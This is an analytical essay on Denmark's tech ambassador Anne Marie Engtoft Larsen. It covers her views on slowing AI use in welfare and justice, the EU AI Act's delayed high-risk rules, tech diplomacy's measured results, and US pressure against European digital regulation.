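Denmark had planned its own age limit of 15 for social platforms from July 2027. But the Commission will not approve new national limits for 12 months while the EU negotiates, according to B.T.'s *Minister vil udfordre EU-stop for dansk aldersgrænse på sociale platforme* (2026). Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the DSA, thinks the Danish limit could be three years away. Christina Egelund, the current digital minister, called the decision unreasonable and promised to challenge it. Engtoft Larsen argues that elected governments should set the limits on technology. In this case an elected government has tried to set one, and the Commission, rather than a company, has delayed it.

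### Slowing the use of AI

When Engtoft Larsen spoke to Radsch, ChatGPT was less than five months old and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. She thought it was a good time "to slow down a little bit", more for the sake of democracy than because of the technology. EU lawmaking is slow, she said, because its designers wanted people and civil society to have a say, and 27 governments can't consult them properly in a few weeks or months.

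Musk and many others had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Engtoft Larsen asked only for a delay in using the new models in some parts of society. This was more practical for Denmark, because a municipality can decide whether a chatbot answers questions about benefits, while a Danish minister can't stop a Californian laboratory from training a model.

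She was happy for a company to use GPT-4 to save energy in its warehouse, but she wanted much more care with welfare, the law and anything else where a mistake could harm a person. She thought some uses should wait and others should need several rounds of approval. In court cases, she wanted the system to be explainable and a human to review the decision.

Radsch had brought up a Black American whom police arrested over a facial recognition match, in a case linked to a state he had never visited. Engtoft Larsen proposed human review in response. But police officers had presumably seen the match before the arrest, so a human was already involved. Review protects people only if the reviewer has the time, information and reason to reject the machine's result.

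The AI Act distinguishes between uses of AI much as she did. It treats AI as high-risk when authorities use it to decide on public benefits or to help judges apply the law, and it requires human oversight of such systems. People can demand an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements generally don't apply to software that saves energy in a warehouse.

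Companies and authorities were supposed to meet these high-risk requirements from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and justice. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the December 2027 date. The protections closest to her demands would then take effect more than four and a half years after she made those demands. Bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

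The delay supports Radsch's objection that law can't keep pace with AI. Engtoft Larsen replied that "of course we can regulate this", because people still decide whether a citizen talks to a chatbot or a doctor. She rejected the idea that AI is a speeding train that people must board or miss. She is right that a public authority can refuse to use a system before any law requires it to. But it is much less clear that her approach works for private companies, which had put chatbots into ordinary products long before the AI Act applied to them.

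### Does caution cost Europe its competitiveness?

Denmark itself helped to reopen the rules. Kroet (2025), in *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*, reports that Stage wanted the Commission's plan for simpler digital rules to cover both the AI Act and the DSA, with "no sacred cows". Engtoft Larsen's predecessor, Klynge, also has doubts about regulation. In *Europe’s (AI) Dilemma*, he asks whether it strikes the right balance when Europe already produces so few of the big technology companies. He works for Dansk Erhverv, a Danish business association, and used to be a vice president at Microsoft. His employers have therefore had an interest in the answer, but the question is still fair.

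At a panel in Davos in January 2026, Engtoft Larsen said, "We're not going to regulate ourselves to success," according to Thian in *Lessons from Europe on strengthening sovereignty through GovTech innovation*. She thought Europe had concentrated on rules and neglected investment, but she didn't think simpler rules would "make or break" a European technology. The bigger problem, in her view, was that after a European start-up's first few funding rounds, the only buyers with enough money are American.

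If she is right, Europe loses little by being cautious and will gain little by loosening its rules. But she gave no figures for what compliance costs a start-up, so this remains an informed opinion. It is also in some tension with her complaint to Euronews Next in 2024 that start-ups see Europe as 27 markets with 27 jurisdictions, which is partly a problem of rules. The two views are consistent if she objects to having many rulebooks but not to having a single strict one.

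Her tone had changed since 2023. She now spoke of urgency and wanted Europe to get back into developing technology. This is consistent with her earlier advice, since a country can build more AI and still keep it away from decisions about benefits. Similarly, the Commission wants to move faster on AI without weakening its core regulations, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

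### Who owns the language data?

AI companies need text and speech to train their models, and Engtoft Larsen thinks communities that supply it should be paid, above all indigenous peoples and other minorities. She compared AI to the iPhone, a private product that relies on publicly funded inventions such as GPS and the internet. But she doubted that payment alone would be enough, because a small community negotiating with a giant company will usually get a bad deal. She would rather see such communities become "tech makers" and not only "takers", by building their own applications from open-source software and other digital public goods, which anyone may use and adapt.

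The proposal's two parts, free public data and payment for communities' data, conflict. Denmark publishes Danish data sets for anyone to train models on, because it expects that few others will make them. This helps the largest American companies, which pay nothing, as much as it helps Danish start-ups. A community that charges for its recordings keeps some control over them, but the recordings are no longer open to everyone. She seems to accept that a rich state, which is used to paying for infrastructure, should give its data away, and to want minorities to be paid for theirs. That distinction is reasonable, but it needs a law to support it.

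The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright, but it doesn't require them to pay anyone. Copyright would only partly help, because it protects particular texts and recordings but not a whole language such as Greenlandic.

### Ministry policy and the larger risks

The AI section of the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2024 strategy, which is government policy, is vaguer than what she told Radsch. The ministry promises to pursue Danish priorities in international forums and in talks with the leading AI companies, and to encourage uses of AI that benefit society. It doesn't distinguish uses that can go ahead from uses that should wait. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry asks companies to be more open about "black-box algorithms" and the data behind them.

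In an earlier statement to the United Nations, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies*, an unnamed Danish speaker called for regulation of everyone who develops, implements or uses AI. That covers more people than Engtoft Larsen's distinction between warehouses and welfare offices, which concerns only those who use it.

She worries mainly about harm to society, such as convincing deepfakes, surveillance, unfair decisions and lost jobs. The ministry's strategy mentions "long-term systemic risks" of AI but doesn't specify them. In the interview, she came closest to the idea that people might lose control of AI when she said that technology does not move by itself and added in passing, "not yet at least". Her confidence that governments can regulate AI depends heavily on technology not moving by itself. That confidence is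 harder to share when companies deploy AI agents that choose their own steps, because the person who decides to use an agent may not know what it will do.

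## How does she combine dialogue with regulation, and what has it achieved?

Engtoft Larsen uses law to set the minimum that every company must meet, and diplomatic dialogue to address what the law leaves out. That includes harm in the years before a law takes effect and things no law is likely to require, such as an app store in Greenlandic. In the interview Hendrix published, she said companies must live up to the laws, but "we have higher expectations of their societal responsibility".

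She argues for dialogue partly because tech companies can be unaware of Danish concerns. People on the American West Coast, she said, don't go to work each morning thinking about what matters most to a Dane. If a platform harms Danish users because nobody at the company has thought about them, an ambassador can help by explaining the problem. But explaining does little when a company understands the harm and profits from it, and in those cases her approach depends on the law.

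Four years after Denmark created the post, Verdict described its purpose as both improving relations with the tech industry and regulating it more effectively. Those aims can conflict. Engtoft Larsen played this down, saying that European regulation was "not an anti-American tech agenda". She thought Silicon Valley's products had added great value to European societies but had also caused problems, and that Europe was catching up after regulating too slowly. EU rules apply to companies of any nationality, but they mainly affect American ones. When the Commission named the first six gatekeepers under the DMA in 2023, five were American and the other was ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The list reflected which companies are largest, but it later made it easy for an American government to call the rules an attack.

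### Four lessons from the first years

In the post *Updating diplomacy*, published by Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, she lists four lessons from tech diplomacy. She had probably been ambassador for about a year when she wrote it, so the lessons describe her working method more than they assess her term.

She begins with access to headquarters. She says it makes a difference, but getting it at the right level takes time and effort. The effort is worthwhile when a government has a specific problem that only the company can solve.

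She also learned that diplomats must have something to offer, and found the industry interested in governments' concerns. Denmark is a small market for these companies, but it has a vote on EU law, and knowing its concerns helps them lobby on that law. So their interest in Denmark probably depends partly on the regulation that the dialogue is meant to supplement.

She writes that tech companies differ from each other as much as countries do, with their own business models, cultures and levels of maturity. A diplomat who has learned to deal with Apple may therefore have little idea how to persuade Meta. Though she doesn't draw this conclusion, these differences are also a reason to prefer law, because persuasion works best on companies that are already willing.

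In her last lesson, she says her unit made other Danish ministries more aware of the foreign-policy and security aspects of technology, and regularly contributed to national policy. This is the easiest of the four lessons to believe, since it doesn't depend on any company changing.

### What the office counted

The office published the 21 performance indicators for the 2021 strategy, so outsiders can at least see what it was trying to do. Most of them count diplomats' activities. One called for at least ten reports a year on technology policy. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador reports in *KPI 6* that it produced about 20, but that count doesn't measure whether the reports changed any minister's decisions.

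Another indicator was a stronger transatlantic dialogue through the annual Cyber and Tech Retreat. According to the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 10*, Denmark had chaired this meeting with Australia since 2019, so the office could largely meet the target by continuing to hold it. A third indicator, listed in the office's *Security*, was to bring at least 20 like-minded countries together for security talks with the industry. The retreat now draws more than 30 countries, so the office probably met that target too.

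Tech for Democracy was the most visible project of her term. Denmark launched it in 2021, ahead of the first Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments convened by the United States, and concluded it at the second summit in 2023. In its 2024 strategy, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark counts more than 200 partners from governments, industry and civil society. They produced the Copenhagen Pledge and more than ten "action coalitions" on issues such as credible information, online violence against women and election integrity. Getting 200 organisations to cooperate takes skill, but the ministry doesn't report how much their work reduced harassment or disinformation.

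More tangibly, the Danish government then set aside 300 million kroner, about €40 million, for the Digital Democracy Initiative from 2023 to 2026. The initiative helps civil society groups in developing countries and crisis regions use technology in their work for democracy and human rights.

Denmark also takes credit for the EU's digital diplomacy, a common approach to technology in foreign policy that member states adopted in July 2022. The ministry says Denmark led the effort and won the support of all 27 governments for its vision. A Politiken headline from September 2022, listed in the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Articles*, attributes the same claim to Engtoft Larsen, saying that Denmark did the groundwork for the EU's mission. It is hard to say how much credit Denmark deserves for a text that 27 governments agreed on, but the EU did open an office in San Francisco that year.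 This is probably the most solid result on the ministry's list, because the office exists and represents the institutions that write the rules.

The spread of tech diplomacy is harder to measure. DiploFoundation's *Tech Diplomacy Practice in Bay area report* (2023) notes that the term has no established definition, and links its use around San Francisco to Denmark's appointment of a tech ambassador in 2017. The same study found 63 countries with a presence in Silicon Valley, Euronews Next reported. Most of them didn't copy Denmark, and the most common arrangement is a technology desk in a consulate. Japan concentrates on trade and Switzerland on scientific exchange.

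### Did any company behave differently?

One indicator in *Responsibility*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, covers the most important outcome, "concrete changes in conduct" by major tech companies, with a target of at least five cases raised for Danish authorities. The office words its targets as though it had already met them, so this isn't a report of five successes. However, its *KPI 3* does say that two years of talks, particularly in the Bay Area, "led to changes in behavior", and then lists results, starting with Google.

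The office was judging its own work here. A company that changes a product has usually heard complaints from users, journalists, regulators and several governments, and it rarely explains which of them persuaded it. To credit the ambassador with a change, one would need to know what the company did before and after she got involved, and whether it had other reasons to change.

Engtoft Larsen's own account suggests that the law has helped bring about change. When Radsch asked how far she was getting with Silicon Valley on privacy, she said she saw a change "to some degree" and that privacy had become more important, partly thanks to the GDPR. She also credited critics such as Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", with making a new kind of conversation possible.

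The clearest Danish case, which concerns the Google laptops and software used in many schools, follows the same pattern. In January 2024 the Danish data protection agency ordered 53 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google for purposes that had no legal basis, such as developing Google's products. By that summer the municipalities' association had reported that, under amended terms, Google would no longer use the data for those purposes. The pressure came from an authority that could make the schools stop using the software, though diplomats may also have helped.

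In 2024, the European Commission opened a case under the DSA over a TikTok scheme that rewarded people with points for watching videos, fearing that the scheme was addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended it within days and made the withdrawal binding in August, less than four months after the case began.

The dialogue may still be useful. Regulators can act only on problems they know about, and an ambassador with good contacts may hear of one early or settle it before anyone needs to open a case. Such successes would leave few public traces. But the documented changes come from enforcement, and the evidence that diplomacy works comes largely from the diplomats themselves.

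### What the critics say

Adam Fejerskov and Robin May Schott wrote the DIIS brief soon after the 2021 strategy appeared. They thought the first attempt at tech diplomacy had failed because its ambitions were far too broad and the companies' leaders wouldn't meet the Danes. Their strongest point is the distinction between Denmark's interests and what it can influence. Cyber regulation, for instance, matters greatly to Denmark, but Denmark probably has little influence over it. They therefore wanted the ambassador to stop relying on conversations with Silicon Valley's leaders and concentrate on one problem, the inequalities that new technology worsens. Denmark could, for example, fund research and investigative journalism on automated systems that discriminate against women, minorities or the poor, and use the findings when negotiating new rules.

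The problem of access seems to have eased. In an August 2021 Politiken headline, tech giants said that when Denmark speaks, they listen, right up to the top. Companies have an incentive to say this to a Danish newspaper, but the largest ones did later sign the Copenhagen Pledge. When the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador announced Engtoft Larsen's move to Copenhagen, she said that the dialogue had "reached a level of maturity" and that her team in California could handle the daily work.

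She partly addressed inequality by arguing for small languages and payment for indigenous communities, and the Digital Democracy Initiative works in poorer countries. But Denmark never made inequality its single priority. Its 2024 strategy has twelve lines of work, from quantum technology to cyber-diplomacy, so the warning about excessive breadth still applies.

The DIIS researchers also objected to mixing political criticism with the promotion of Danish business. Contrary to their advice, the office's targets included ten export or investment opportunities, and its *KPI 4* calls diplomatic and commercial interests "two sides of the same coin". These interests sometimes align, but a government that wants a company's next investment has a reason to treat it leniently. Apple, Google and Meta all have large data centres in Denmark.

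Kurbalija, who says only the EU can negotiate AI rules, told Euronews Next that cybersecurity is the one area where member states can still make their own laws. Even there, the EU has passed laws of its own, though each state remains responsible for its national security.

Engtoft Larsen's office can still use what it learns in California to help Danish ministers negotiate in Brussels. The EU's own office in San Francisco poses a harder problem for her. If Denmark's best result was to give the EU a voice there, it also created a more powerful competitor for the companies' attention. DiploFoundation found that 24 of the 27 member states were already present in Silicon Valley. Engtoft Larsen complains that start-ups see Europe as 27 markets, and companies could similarly complain about dealing with 24 European delegations. A separate Danish voice is easiest to defend on subjects the EU won't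 raise, such as the Greenlandic language, or when a Danish authority has a problem of its own.

Another worry is that diplomats may go to work for the industry, and even an honest one may hesitate to offend a possible employer. In early 2020 Casper Klynge left the ambassador's post for Microsoft, where he led relations with European governments. No one has shown that he favoured Microsoft while in office. But Engtoft Larsen's first lesson was that good contacts take years to build, and a company that hires an ambassador gains those contacts, along with inside knowledge of how governments think.

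Her own move, to the small Danish firm Sparrow Quantum, raises less concern about Big Tech, although Computerworld reports that the firm wants state support. The ministry wants some movement between government and industry, since its 2024 strategy calls for recruiting experts with industry experience. A waiting period before former ambassadors may lobby would address much of the problem without keeping those experts out.

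### From responsibility to European strength

The 2021 strategy was mainly about how technology companies should behave. Digital Watch's *Denmark’s Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) summarises it as a call for technology to uphold democratic values and human rights and to help solve global problems, especially the climate crisis. Altinget, a Danish political news site, reported in its headline that the government wanted to curb the tech giants and take the power back.

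By May 2024, Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was writing that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules". It still wanted companies to accept more responsibility, but it also wanted stronger European technology companies, so it proposed lower costs for business, a larger internal market and a forum where European governments and tech companies could meet. Engtoft Larsen told Euronews Next that the aim was to make Europe a "tech superpower", because large overseas companies still determined the tech landscape for the whole continent.

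This was only a change of emphasis. *Democracy*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, shows that one of the 2021 targets was already a dialogue with ten European companies, aimed at forming a European tech alliance. The change was not a response to Donald Trump's second presidency, because the ministry published the new strategy six months before the American election.

Stronger European tech companies would solve only part of the problem she describes. A European cloud company would reduce Denmark's dependence on another country, because it would be within reach of European courts and no foreign president could order it to cut off a Danish hospital. But its power still wouldn't be democratic, since Danes couldn't vote out its board any more than they can vote out Microsoft's.

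### Washington turns against the rules

In 2021 she expected help from the United States. In *Updating diplomacy* she noted that President Biden had appointed officials known for wanting to regulate tech, and she hoped for closer alignment through the new EU-US Trade and Technology Council. The council's ministers last met in April 2024.

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his government treated the European rules as discrimination against American companies. In February he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations, and he repeated the threat in August. In December the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA. The State Department then imposed US entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

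Some companies changed their positions when the US government changed. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's use of independent fact-checkers in the United States, accused Europe of making laws that institutionalise censorship and said he would work with Trump to resist governments that do this. Engtoft Larsen had told Radsch that democratic governments should design technology together with companies "who hold the same values dear". Dialogue is much harder to rely on if a company's stated values can change within weeks of an election. For the time being, Meta kept its fact-checkers in the EU, where dropping them could have caused it trouble under the DSA.

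Engtoft Larsen spoke at Davos on 21 January 2026, the same day that Trump, also in Davos, withdrew his threat to impose tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries over his demand for Greenland. According to Thian, she wanted Europe to end its long reliance on foreign technology, but she rejected protectionism. "I don't want to buy a worst-off product just because it's European," she said. She wanted great European products, developed in open and competitive markets.

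Achim Berg, a German government adviser on the same panel, said that successful American companies get at least half their orders from the government. If so, open competition may not be enough. A European state that waits to buy a local product until it is the best available may wait forever, because products improve partly through such orders. Engtoft Larsen would presumably answer that Europe has plenty of talent and lacks investors, but public contracts can also attract investors.

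She also said that over the past year the Danish government had been asking American suppliers how they could guarantee it more control and security. Denmark has more leverage in these talks than in most of her earlier ones, because it is a paying customer and can buy elsewhere. In June 2025 its digital ministry announced that it would start replacing Microsoft's office software with a free alternative. But American suppliers can't promise to disobey the American government. That month, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent.

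She still thought Europe should keep its rules. She said ministers from the Global South had urged Europe to hold its position because it was setting basic standards where no others existed. She also thought regulation and investment could support each other.

The documentary *Techplomacy*, directed by Susanne Kovács, follows her as ambassador and premiered in Copenhagen in March 2026. The producer's description, Good Company Pictures' *Techplomacy* (2026), says she aims to create regulation that can limit the companies' power. This fairly describes her aim, though an ambassador can only argue for such rules. The synopsis in the Danish Film Institute's *Techplomacy* (2026) is more dramatic, setting her work in a "largely unregulated digital world" and warning that all progress might be wiped out under Trump.

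By the time of the premiere, the GDPR had applied for almost eight years and the main duties of the DSA and DMA for about two, so the first description was out of date. The warning is partly right. An American president can't repeal a European law, but he can make it expensive to enforce by threatening tariffs. Denmark can't negotiate those tariffs on its own, because the EU also controls its trade policy.
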